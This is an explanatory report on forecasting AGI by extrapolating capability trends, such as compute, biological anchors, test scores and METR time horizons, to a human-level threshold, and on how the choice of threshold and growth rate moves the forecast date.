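# Forecasting AGI by Extending a Capability Trend to Human Level

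## How a trend line becomes a date for AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that does essentially all intellectual work at least as well as skilled humans. Officials, investors and AI companies plan around guesses about when AGI might arrive. Forecasters make these guesses by surveying AI researchers, running prediction markets, modeling how much computing power the world will have, or extrapolating trends. Trend extrapolation means fitting a curve to past measurements and extending it into the future.

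To forecast AGI by trend extrapolation, a forecaster chooses a measure of AI ability, a curve to fit to its past values, and a threshold, the value on that measure that will count as human level. The date at which the extended curve reaches the threshold is the crossing point, which the forecaster takes as the arrival date of AGI. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, describes this method in its blog post *Beyond The Last Horizon*, but then has trouble defining the human level.

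### From a curve to a date

The measure can be almost anything that people have recorded for long enough. Forecasters have used the computing power that goes into training AI models (sometimes with a threshold taken from the human brain), scores on tests, and the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, count it in the method's favour that it rests on observed data. They also point to Moore's law, the long-running growth in the number of transistors on a chip, as a neighbouring case in which extrapolation did reasonably well. (Language models drafted most of the review's text; its human authors directed and checked it.)

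The usual curve is an exponential, in which the measure doubles at equal intervals. An exponential is a straight line on a chart whose vertical axis climbs by multiples (1, 10, 100), which is why people talk of "extending a line". Growth can also be superexponential, with each doubling taking less time than the one before, or logistic, starting out like an exponential and then levelling off. It is hard to tell from the early part of a logistic curve where the ceiling lies. In the notes to its results page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, says it did not fit a logistic curve partly because the data show no slowdown yet, so small differences in the early points would produce wildly different ceilings.

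For an exponential the arithmetic is short. If the measure has the value V at the start date and doubles every D months, then after m months it has the value V × 2^(m/D). Setting that equal to the threshold and solving for m gives:

crossing date = start date + doubling time × log2(threshold ÷ current value)

The number of doublings left is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the threshold to the current value. Suppose an invented measure stands at 5 on 1 January 2027 and doubles every eight months, and human level is 320. The ratio is 64, which is six doublings, so the measure reaches human level 48 months later, on 1 January 2031. If human level were 1,280 instead, the measure would need two more doublings, and the date would move to May 2032. With the original threshold but a doubling time of ten months, the date would be January 2032.

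The logarithm reduces the effect of errors in the threshold but does not eliminate it. If the threshold is a thousand times too low, the forecast date is about ten doublings too early, which in this example is nearly seven years. An error in the doubling time lengthens or shortens the whole wait in proportion. The formula also gives a date for any positive finite threshold, whether or not that number has anything to do with human ability.

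### What counts as AGI

Published definitions of AGI differ in how capable a system must be. Surveys of AI researchers often ask about "high-level machine intelligence". Sarma and colleagues, following a survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, describe this as AI that could do the work of "most human professions" at least as well as an ordinary person in the job. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind plan for "Exceptional AGI", a system that matches or exceeds the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks.

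The 99th percentile of skilled adults is above the typical practitioner on any scale where people differ, so the same rising curve would reach the survey's threshold before DeepMind's. Physical work has the opposite effect, because "most human professions" may well include plumbers and nurses, much of whose work falls outside the DeepMind definition. A curve fitted to desk work gives no date for those professions. A definition that requires essentially all intellectual work at the level of skilled humans sets a skill level between the two and covers a broader range of intellectual work than either.

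Surveys give some idea of how far the choice of definition can move a date. Sarma and colleagues report that AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median of 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116 for the full automation of labour. These dates are opinions, not extrapolations from a trend. Part of the 69-year gap probably comes from wording, since the same review notes that changing the framing within one definition can shift answers by ten to fifteen years, but the gap is far larger than that.

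A forecaster also needs to specify which event the date refers to. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from when it spreads into widely used products and when it measurably affects society. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right. A curve of measured ability is evidence only about when the capability first exists.

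### AGI on a sliding scale: Ngo's t-AGI

In *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, Richard Ngo (2023) proposed treating AGI as a matter of degree instead of a yes-or-no question. He calls a system a t-AGI if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t for each task, and his examples of t run from one second to one year. The time limit applies only to the humans. Ngo told a commenter that he meant to compare what AI systems can do in any amount of time with what people can do in a bounded amount.

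| Time t | Tasks on which a t-AGI would beat most experts |
|---|---|
| 1 second | Quick trivia, basic intuitions about physics, recognising objects, judging whether a sentence is grammatical |
| 1 minute | Questions about a short text or video, common-sense reasoning, looking up facts |
| 1 hour | Exams, short articles, most tasks in white-collar jobs (diagnosing a patient, giving a legal opinion) |
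| 1 day | Insightful essays, business negotiations, new apps, scientific experiments |
| 1 month | Founding a startup, supervising a large project, writing an operating system, making novel discoveries |
| 1 year | Basically everything |

Ngo stops at a year because people can almost always break a longer project, such as the proof of Fermat's last theorem, into parts that do not require the full context. One commenter disagreed, arguing that a person needs more than a year to become a surgeon or to learn higher mathematics from scratch, and that an AI system that could not learn a new profession would still leave work that only humans can do.

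Ngo orders tasks by time mainly because staying coherent over a long stretch is hard, for people as well as machines. The longer an episode lasts, the further a language model moves from its training data. Training on long tasks also takes more computing power and calendar time, which limits how much data developers can gather. A commenter who had helped to design a new kind of lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) thought that tasks of the same length could differ too much in difficulty. Summarising a 10,000-page book and doing original research on a lidar might each take a person a month. The commenter expected AI to manage the summary soon but thought the research was beyond language models without new algorithms. Ngo granted that AI would not master all one-month tasks at once, but he held that it would master them closer together than people would otherwise expect.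 The framework needs at least this much clustering, because a single value of t would reveal little about a system's abilities if tasks of equal length varied widely in difficulty.

The same comment thread holds an early crossing-point forecast. Daniel Kokotajlo, now of the AI Futures Project, asked how long it would be until AI systems could act coherently over several days, and Ngo gave what he called a very haphazard answer. He put the systems of 2023 at one second, took a day as roughly 10,000 seconds, and guessed that t would grow tenfold every year and a half, reaching several days in six to seven years. The formula gives six years, since tenfold growth in 18 months is a doubling about every 5.4 months and a factor of 10,000 is about 13.3 doublings. Ngo added that more careful work might persuade him to double or halve the 1.5-year figure, which would change the six years to anywhere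 between three and twelve.

Kokotajlo accepted the measure but disagreed about the curve. He expected t to grow slowly at first and then ever faster, partly because skill at shorter tasks would carry over to longer ones and partly because AI systems would begin to speed up AI research. He and Ngo roughly agreed on where things stood in 2023, and Kokotajlo said their views would not diverge strongly until it was nearly too late to act on the difference.

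### Task length, planning and running time

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) credit Ngo with proposing to express AI ability in human time, and they turn a version of that proposal into a number METR can measure. A system's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. A system with a 50% time horizon of two hours would succeed about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

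A time horizon is a narrower measure than t-AGI. Kwa and colleagues caution that a one-month horizon on software tasks would not be a one-month AGI, since they test only software and research work. A time horizon also does not require the system to outperform people, because the human times are used to rate the difficulty of the tasks. A task's length must come from a single coherent piece of work. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could divide them up and finish in an hour.

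METR (2026), in a note on the measure's limitations, explains that a time horizon is the amount of serial human labour that an AI system can replace with a 50% success rate. Many readers take it for the length of time that the system can work alone, but the note says that AI systems usually finish the tasks they solve much faster than people do. It cites a horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines running time directly, by looking at how long the company's coding agent, Claude Code, works before it stops. The median turn lasted around 45 seconds and the 99.9th percentile was about 42 minutes, according to the passage that the newsletter Latent Space quotes. These times are much shorter than the horizon partly because AI systems work faster than people, and partly because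 in ordinary use Claude pauses to ask for feedback and users interrupt it, which does not happen in METR's tests.

A planning horizon, by contrast, is how far ahead an agent plans and keeps its actions directed at a goal. Someone who plants an oak for their grandchildren plans decades ahead but does only an afternoon's work. In METR's typical multi-hour task, a programmer debugs a complex system, and each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already failed. This work may last all day but hardly require a plan beyond the next fix.

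Forecasters blur the distinction between time horizons and planning horizons. The AI Futures Project's post, for example, uses the terms interchangeably. The two are related, since an agent that loses track of its goal will fail at most long tasks. But a long plan is not evidence of a long time horizon, and a human's planning horizon can't be compared directly with a machine's time horizon because they are different quantities.

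### What a principled crossing point would need

The varied objections to these forecasts can be grouped under four conditions that a sound crossing point would have to meet. The list is this report's own and is not quoted from any forecaster.

1. The forecaster measures humans and machines on the same quantity.
2. Humans have a definite value on it.
3. There is a reason why a machine that reaches this value would have general ability.
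4. There is a reason to expect the curve to continue until then.

A family marks a child's height on a door frame and wants to predict when she will be as tall as her mother. The first two conditions hold, because the same tape measure works for both of them and the mother's height can be measured. The other two fail. Growth speeds up in adolescence and then stops, so a straight line through the early marks can miss the date and will eventually predict an impossible height. Reaching her mother's height also doesn't make a girl an adult.

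A time horizon grades tasks by how long they take humans, but this does not by itself establish what time horizon humans have. The AI Futures Project argues that the most principled forecast would identify the skills that let people carry out long projects, find the time horizon that indicates mastery of them, and work out how those skills affect later progress. The group said it could not do any of this and based its forecast on experts' guesses instead.

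Sarma and colleagues call the link between what forecasters can measure and general intelligence unclear, and they warn that developers may tune their systems to a test once it becomes a target. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), argues that the gap already shows. On his reading of OpenAI's data about its own staff's work, the length of real research tasks that AI completes at 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. Four months of data from one company can't establish a long-run rate, but they do show that two measures of "task length" can have different slopes and so give different dates for the same threshold. METR's researchers also see a measurement problem. The full title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) adds that these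 capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

Whether the curve continues depends partly on what drives it. Sarma and colleagues observe that extrapolation assumes continuity and cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau. Shah and colleagues also assume continuity, in that they expect no large jumps in general capability as long as inputs such as computing power and research effort rise gradually. But they explicitly set no limit on how fast progress might go in calendar time, because automated research could accelerate it. Their assumption therefore supports a crossing date less than it might seem to. To get a date from it, a forecaster would also have to know how fast the inputs will grow and how much each increase will improve capability.

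## Human level taken from the brain or from test scores

Forecasters used charts to predict when AGI would arrive decades before METR began measuring task length. The older charts mostly showed computing power, and the threshold was an estimate of the human brain's computing power. Test scores later provided another kind of threshold, the score people get on the same questions. Machines have now passed thresholds of both kinds.

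### Moravec's retina

In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, Hans Moravec (1998), a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, started from the retina because researchers understand its function better than that of most nervous tissue. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, each signalling edges or movement in its own patch of the image, and the retina handles about ten images a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to find one edge or movement, so matching the retina takes about a billion instructions per second.

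Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalled how he had estimated the whole brain's computing power by scaling up from the retina. For his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he scaled by the number of neurons and arrived at 10 trillion operations per second. In the 1990s he switched to volume, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so his estimate rose to 100 trillion.

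Moravec got his dates by plotting how the cost of computing had fallen and reading off when a machine with the power of a brain would reach a given price. The AI researcher Paul Christiano quoted the relevant passage of *Mind Children* in a comment on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of such forecasts. Moravec expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach 10 trillion operations per second before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer to match it by 2030. His later estimate of the brain's computing power was ten times higher, which on its own should have delayed the dates by the time prices take to halve more than three times. But newer data also showed prices falling faster, and the date for the $1,000 machine stayed at about 2030.

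The hardware half of the forecast held up well. In 2004, as Moravec noted, Virginia Tech linked 1,100 Macintosh computers for about six million dollars and measured more than 10 trillion operations per second, but this did not produce human-level intelligence. Whether that refutes Moravec depends on what he had predicted. Yudkowsky says he expected strong AI around 2010, while Christiano thought this uncharitable and read the book as placing the big effects somewhere between 2010 and 2030. In the abstract of *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) argued that AI improves as fast as researchers get access to faster machines, which suggests that the cheap computer matters more than the supercomputer. Brain-level computing power reaches cheap computers twenty years after it reaches supercomputers, so a forecaster who had the brain's operations per second exactly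 right would still have to decide how cheap they must become. The comparison with the retina does not help with that decision.

The futurist Ray Kurzweil applied the same method with a higher estimate of the brain's computing power. By Yudkowsky's account, Kurzweil in 2001 put the brain at 2 × 10^16 operations per second and expected a $1,000 computer to match it in 2023. His estimate was 2,000 times Moravec's 1988 figure, a difference of about 11 doublings. Kurzweil then extended the trend for another three decades. At a talk around 2004, Yudkowsky asked him why chips would keep improving at the old pace once their designers were machines that think thousands of times faster than people. Kurzweil replied that faster research was what would keep the trend going. Yudkowsky was unpersuaded, because human researchers had produced the trend and he saw no reason for it to stay the same after machines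 replaced them.

### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated the total computation needed to train an AI model, rather than the computing power needed to run a brain, as Moravec had. She then asked in what year a developer could afford that much computation. She measured it in FLOPs, which are single arithmetic operations. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 had taken about 10^23 of them to train. Her target was a "transformative" model, one whose copies would together affect the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. This definition concerns effects, so it is not quite the same as AGI. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra (2020) warned that her numbers were "very much in flux".

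Since nobody knew the training requirement, she took six guesses from biology and weighted them by how plausible she found each one. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, summarised them in 2022:

| Anchor | Assumption about training | Central estimate (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Takes as much computation as a human brain performs from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
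| Neural network, short horizon | Brain-like processing power, 1 to 1,000 subjective seconds of data per learning signal | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes, with years of data per learning signal | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | As above, 1,000 to 1 million subjective seconds | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | As above, 1 million to 1 billion subjective seconds | 10^37 | 20% |
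| Evolution | Takes as much computation as all nervous systems have performed since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None | All six estimates are much too low | – | 10% |

The lifetime and evolution anchors are both meant to estimate the computation that "trained" the human brain, but they differ by a factor of ten trillion. For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that the average ancestor computed about as much as a nematode worm and that about 10^21 ancestors were alive at any time.

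The neural network anchors carry 65% of the weight. Cotra assumed that the model would do about as much computation per "subjective second" as a brain does per second. A subjective second is the time in which a model processes as much data as a person takes in during one second, which for reading is three or four words. Cotra used research on how neural networks scale to estimate how many data points a network would need, given its number of parameters (the values adjusted in training). The number of subjective seconds in each data point is what Cotra called the effective horizon length, defined roughly as the amount of data needed to tell whether a small change to the model has made it better or worse. For a model that answers true-or-false questions about a sentence, it might be the length of the sentence. For a model learning to run a company, it could be years if only the company's eventual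 fate shows whether a decision was good. A longer horizon means that each data point requires more computation.

Despite its similar name, METR's time horizon describes what tasks a finished system can do, while Cotra's horizon length describes how a model learns. A language model that learns by predicting the next word gets a learning signal after every word, so its horizon length in Cotra's sense is about a subjective second or less. Once trained, the same model may complete programming tasks that take a person hours.

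To turn the FLOP estimates into dates, Cotra projected three trends. Every two to three years, better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a given result. The price of computation would halve about every two and a half years until it had fallen a millionfold. Spending on the largest training runs would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. Multiplied together, these trends give the growth in effective compute, the amount of computation that developers can afford, adjusted for how efficiently they use it. Epoch AI gives the resulting chance of transformative AI as about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

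### Why should the brain's computation fix the date?

Yudkowsky thought Cotra had repeated Moravec's mistake with better statistics. His first premise is that the arrival of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power a builder needs at each level of knowledge. Only the first can be graphed neatly. The computing power required falls as knowledge grows, and AGI arrives when the available computing power meets that requirement, but nobody can plot how the requirement falls over time.

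His second premise is that the brain is a single data point, evidence only of how much computation evolution needed using methods unlike those of engineers. Yudkowsky illustrated the weakness of forecasting from it by replacing computation with energy. A brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would forecast AGI for the year in which computers could draw 20 watts. People reject that argument at once because they know how differently brains and chips use energy. He thinks they accept the same argument about computation only because they don't know how differently brains and AGIs will use it.

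The third premise is that researchers look for methods that need less computation and, given decades, find them. Moravec couldn't have known in 1988 that the field would move to networks that take vast amounts of computation to train, and Yudkowsky expected the method behind Cotra's estimate to go out of date as well. Cotra did account for algorithmic progress, as a steady reduction in the computation required. Yudkowsky replied that algorithms don't improve that way. Taken literally, a steady reduction implied that someone using 2006 techniques could have matched any AI result of 2021 with about fifty times as much computing power. But researchers in 2006 could barely train deep networks, and extra computing power would not have helped them much.

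In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, Christiano compared how much hardware and software had contributed to progress in computer chess. With modern algorithms, a program could have won the 1995 world computer championship using about a fiftieth of the computing that the actual winner used. With modern hardware, it could have won for well under a thousandth of what the winner spent, so by this measure hardware contributed far more than software. But Christiano added that the comparison reverses if the goal is to match the play of 2015, because the old algorithms basically can't reach that level with any amount of computing. Treating better algorithms as a reduction in the computation needed therefore works reasonably well for a standard that existing methods can already meet, but AGI forecasts concern a standard that no existing method has met.

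In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy, answered that Yudkowsky had attacked a claim Cotra did not make, and quoted passages in which she allowed for entirely different routes to transformative AI. She reasoned that by the time developers can afford the brute-force route, somebody will probably have succeeded by that route or a cheaper one. On this reading, the brain gives a soft upper bound on the date. Cotra still treated the result as a central estimate because she thought other considerations pointed to a later date. Karnofsky developed the upper-bound idea in a separate post, *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, where he also agreed with critics about most of the specific weaknesses they had raised.

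He also responded to the 20-watt argument. He would take a forecast based on power seriously if AI systems got steadily better as they used more of it, if they had shown insect-like abilities at about the power consumption of an insect, and if they were only now coming within a few orders of magnitude of the brain. He thought that computation had roughly this record and that power did not. This is a fair reply to the claim that the arguments from computation and power are equally bad. But it supports a correlation between computation and ability, which can hold for a long time without indicating where on the scale general intelligence begins.

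An upper bound also requires that the brute-force route would work. Yudkowsky thought it probably wouldn't, and suspected that a scaled-up GPT would level off at about the ability he imagined for GPT-4. Karnofsky thought that something close to the existing method probably would work after decades of further development. Models have since gone well beyond GPT-4, but partly by using more computation while answering, which was not part of the approach Yudkowsky was criticising. His specific guess now looks too pessimistic, but it is unclear whether the original approach would have been enough.

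The two also disagreed about the track record. Yudkowsky cited "Platt's law", a half-serious rule that forecasters always put strong AI thirty years away, and noted that a 2020 report with a median of 2050 fitted it perfectly. Karnofsky replied that past forecasts follow the rule only loosely and that his own median, after reading the report, was forty years away. He also defended Moravec, arguing that most people in 1988 would have dismissed human-level AI as nowhere close, and that if it arrives by the middle of this century, Moravec's guess of 2010 to 2020 will have been much closer than theirs. But that would be weak support for Moravec's retina calculation, because anyone who guessed "a few decades" for any reason would deserve the same credit.

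Yudkowsky gave few dates. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 review of the dispute, mentions an even-odds bet on 2030 that he made "not totally seriously".

### What the forecast got wrong

The blogger Scott Alexander revisited the forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) and found that most of Cotra's structural assumptions had held. Progress since 2020 had come largely from more computation, spending and hardware prices had moved roughly as she expected, and no change of method had made the old measurements useless. But he considered a date in the 2050s no longer plausible. In 2022, Cotra had already moved her median to 2040.

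The main error was in the growth of effective compute. Alexander relied on a 2025 assessment by John Crox, which used Epoch AI data to evaluate a successor to Cotra's model. The forecasts put growth in effective compute at about 3.6-fold a year, but the actual figure was about 10.7-fold. Most of the gap came from algorithmic progress. Cotra had assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, while Epoch's data implied a threefold annual gain.

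Cotra's figure came mainly from a study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 program, had halved about every 16 months. She slowed this to two to three years because she suspected that researchers improve faster on a narrow, well-defined test than they would on the way to a transformative model. She wrote that she had spent less time on this part than on any other main component. Later research found that measured progress can vary tenfold with the difficulty of the task, and matching AlexNet had become easy. Her adjustment increased the error but didn't account for all of it, since a 16-month halving time is still only a 1.7-fold gain per year.

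The formula for a crossing point shows why the growth rate mattered more than the choice of anchor. Going from GPT-3 to the middle of Cotra's range takes about a trillionfold increase, which would take almost 22 years at 3.6-fold a year and less than 12 at 10.7-fold. Moving the threshold by a factor of a thousand, somewhat more than the gap between her short and medium horizons, changes the date by roughly three to five years. Alexander similarly points out that the model's estimates hardly change when the extreme anchors are removed and only a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days is kept.

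He also argues that METR's results have ruled out the anchor with a horizon of seconds, because AI systems already complete tasks that take people hours and AGI has not arrived. This confuses Cotra's horizon length with METR's. Models trained on next-word prediction can do hour-long tasks, which could equally count in favour of short horizons, since it shows that a model can learn from very short signals and still do long work.

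David Schneider-Joseph, a reader of the retrospective, found a problem with the threshold itself, which Alexander passed on in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*. To set the threshold, Cotra estimated that the algorithms of 2020 were about 300 times less efficient than the brain, give or take a factor of ten, based on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of these comparisons would have given nearly the same answer in 2000 or 2040. If so, the estimate was not specific to the algorithms of 2020, and there was no good reason to start the discount for algorithmic progress in that year. At Cotra's own rate, twenty years of progress halves the requirement eight times, so moving the starting year by twenty years could change the requirement by a factor of more than 200.

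With the growth rates corrected, Crox's version of the successor model gives AGI in 2030, and Alexander finds this encouraging because it "matches the current vibes". Agreement with current opinion is only modest evidence, because AGI has not arrived to confirm the date and forecasters who hold that opinion have been reading models of this kind for years. Alexander leaves open whether the anchors averaged out to something sensible by design or by luck. The episode does show that Cotra's model greatly understated the uncertainty, since it put less than a 10% chance on dates as early as today's typical forecast. The AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn pointed out in his review that this was partly because Cotra had entered important growth rates as single values instead of ranges.

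### Human marks on tests

The difficulty in taking human level from test scores is deciding which people's scores to use. Tests do seem to avoid the problem with using brains, because people and machines answer the same questions and are scored on the same scale.

MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to law, has a widely quoted expert level of about 90%. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, who introduced the exam in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), estimated this figure rather than testing experts on MMLU. They used the scores of 95th-percentile candidates on the real exams that some of the questions came from, and made educated guesses for the rest. The figure therefore approximates the combined score of a different specialist in each subject. Ordinary people recruited online scored 34.5%, and GPT-3 had already beaten that with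 43.9% when the paper appeared. Google reported 90.0% for its Gemini Ultra model in December 2023. AI therefore reached human level on this exam in 2020 if the standard is ordinary people, or in 2023 if it is experts, yet in 2026 Alexander still described AGI as something that nobody had invented. MMLU shows that a system can match specialists across many subjects on short questions with known answers. It doesn't test longer work, so a high score doesn't show whether the system could do a specialist's job.

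François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests to depend less on knowledge. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few examples of coloured grids changing according to a hidden rule and has to apply the rule to a new grid. On the second version, ARC-AGI-2, human test-takers averaged 60%, but each task was solved by at least two people. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, measured Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 77% in early 2026, well above the human average but below the 100% that people achieved collectively. A forecaster who had set human level at 60% would have announced that AI had reached it on this test, while one who had set it at 100% would not. Neither threshold came with an argument that a system reaching it could also do other intellectual work, which is one of the conditions for a sound crossing point.

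ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the grids with small interactive environments whose rules the player has to discover. People can solve all of them, and the best AI system at launch scored about 0.5%. In September the foundation published two scores for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test, and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. The foundation uses the lower score to compare the model with others. Whether the model fell well short of the top mark or matched it depends on how much of the surrounding software counts as part of the AI system.

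OpenAI described the test as saturated. The ARC Prize Foundation, which set the test, stated that it was not claiming that Astra is AGI. The foundation therefore does not regard a near-perfect score as enough to establish general intelligence, though its statement doesn't prove that Astra falls short of AGI.

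## How METR measures time horizons and projects them

Tests such as MMLU and ARC-AGI each have their own scale, so once models reach the top of one, the trend line ends and a forecaster has to start again on a harder test. METR tried to avoid this by putting tasks of very different difficulty on one scale, the time a skilled person needs to do them. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the post that announced the measure, METR reasoned that time should matter because AI agents seem to struggle more with stringing many actions together than with knowing how to do any single step.

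### From tasks to a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks. The shortest 66 take a person between one and 30 seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script. METR wrote these to measure early models, since GPT-3 failed every longer task. Another 97 tasks come from the HCAST collection and take from one minute to 30 hours. One is to repair the input files of a molecular simulation (9 minutes), and another is to write a script that converts data from one format to another (56 minutes). The remaining seven, from the RE-Bench set, are machine-learning research problems that METR rates at eight hours each.

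METR then timed people on the tasks, recording more than 800 attempts that took 2,529 hours in total. Most of the people were professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average. A task's length is normally the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. If two people take one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours (the square root of 1 × 4), while the ordinary average is two and a half. The geometric mean suits times that differ by ratios, as these did. According to METR's note on the measure's limitations, using the ordinary average would have raised the average lengths by about 25%. METR had no usable times for 21 of the HCAST tasks, so its researchers estimated their lengths.

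Each AI model made about eight attempts at each task, using tools for running commands and code. METR counted every attempt as a success or a failure and fitted this curve to each model's results:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

- p is the probability that the model succeeds at a task.
- t is the length of the task in human time.
- h is the model's 50% time horizon, which the fit has to find.
- β is how steeply the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, which the fit also has to find.
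- σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

Suppose a model has a horizon of one hour and a β of 1, with natural logarithms. On a one-hour task, log h and log t are equal, so the model's chance of success is σ(0), or 50%. Its chance is 80% on a 15-minute task and 20% on a four-hour task, so its 80% horizon is 15 minutes. In general, the 80% horizon is h × 4^(−1/β). Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% ones, which corresponds to a β of about 0.8 to 1.

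The curve has only two fitted parameters, so the 80% horizon is tied to the 50% horizon. METR warns in a note that a model's 80% horizon can fall when the model gets better at very hard tasks, because the new successes flatten the whole curve.

### From horizons to a doubling time

Kwa and colleagues measured 12 leading models from 2019 to 2025. GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3 had one of 110 minutes. They plotted the logarithm of each horizon against the model's release date and fitted a straight line, which gave a doubling time of 207 days. Refitting the line to 10,000 random resamples of the tasks and attempts gave a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizon doubled every 204 days.

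METR is more confident in the slope of this line than in any one model's horizon. If the suite contains tasks that are easy for their length, all the models' horizons rise together, which shifts the line up without changing its slope.

If the error in estimated task lengths differs between short and long tasks, it changes the slope of the trend. This probably happened when METR applied its method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of bug fixes from public software projects, and got a doubling time of about 70 days, compared with 143 days for the 2024 models on its own tasks. The SWE-bench task lengths came from annotators' estimates. METR counted the fixes in the shortest category as 3.9 minutes each, but its own contractors took about 33 minutes on average for the four they tried. Underestimating the length of short tasks makes weak models look worse without much affecting strong ones, so progress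 looks faster than it was.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, William Fithian (2026) questions whether equal ratios of human time are equal steps in difficulty. Fithian reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between two and 30 minutes, but outside that range the line was nearly straight. Going from a three-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This may have made progress look faster than it was in 2023 and 2024, when the best horizon rose from about four minutes to about 40, but it does not explain the rapid growth after that.

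### Why one month?

Kwa and colleagues extended their trend line to a time horizon of one month, not to "human level". They counted a month as 167 working hours because people can't work around the clock. They wanted to know when AI systems might produce large economic value or carry out catastrophic actions on their own, and they gave two reasons for thinking a month was about right.

METR had two reasons for projecting when AI would reach a one-month time horizon. First, Ngo had listed founding a startup and making novel discoveries among the one-month tasks. Second, new employees begin to be useful after about a month, so a system that could handle a month-long task might be able to learn the background knowledge of a job as they do, and then do work that depends on it.

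Both reasons concern what a system could do with a one-month horizon. Neither implies that humans can't complete tasks longer than a month, and Kwa and colleagues note that an AGI could technically have an infinite time horizon. The argument from new employees gives only a rough threshold, because the article Kwa and colleagues cite says settling into a job can take anywhere from a few weeks to more than a year. Moving the threshold from one month to twelve would add 3.6 doublings, or about two years at 207 days per doubling.

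The paper's introduction puts the one-month horizon between mid-2028 and mid-2031, while its discussion gives an 80% confidence interval from mid-2028 to mid-2030. The narrower range fits the main analysis, which has a central estimate of mid-2029 and an interval about two years wide. If the faster growth of 2024 and 2025 continued, the date would move up to 2027 or even late 2026.

These intervals account for uncertainty from the small number of tasks and models, noise in the human times and some choices of method. They leave out future changes in the trend and differences between the test tasks and real work, to which Kwa and colleagues attribute most of their uncertainty. Many readers nevertheless took the result as confirmation that AGI was five years away. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, an essay in the newsletter Second Thoughts, countered that the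 study provides little evidence about when AGI will arrive, except against the most aggressive forecasts. METR's later data weaken the case against those forecasts, because time horizons have grown much faster since 2024.

### Errors in the level and errors in the slope

Kwa and colleagues use o1, a model that OpenAI released in December 2024, to show how errors affect the projection. The model had a horizon of 39 minutes. A one-month horizon is about 257 times as long, or eight doublings, which would take about 4.8 years at the 218-day doubling time they use in this example. If the true doubling time were twice as long, that would add 4.8 years. If o1's true horizon were half as long, that would add only one doubling, or 0.6 years.

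The same calculation can be done with newer figures. In January 2026, METR replaced its task suite with Time Horizon 1.1, a larger suite with more long tasks. METR (2026) listed Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, with a time horizon of 320 minutes. A horizon of one work month is almost exactly five doublings longer.

| Starting point | Doubling time | Doublings needed | One-month horizon |
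|---|---|---|---|
| o1, 39 minutes | 218 days | 8 | September 2029 |
| o1, if its horizon were half as long | 218 days | 9 | April 2030 |
| o1, if doublings took twice as long | 436 days | 8 | Mid-2034 |
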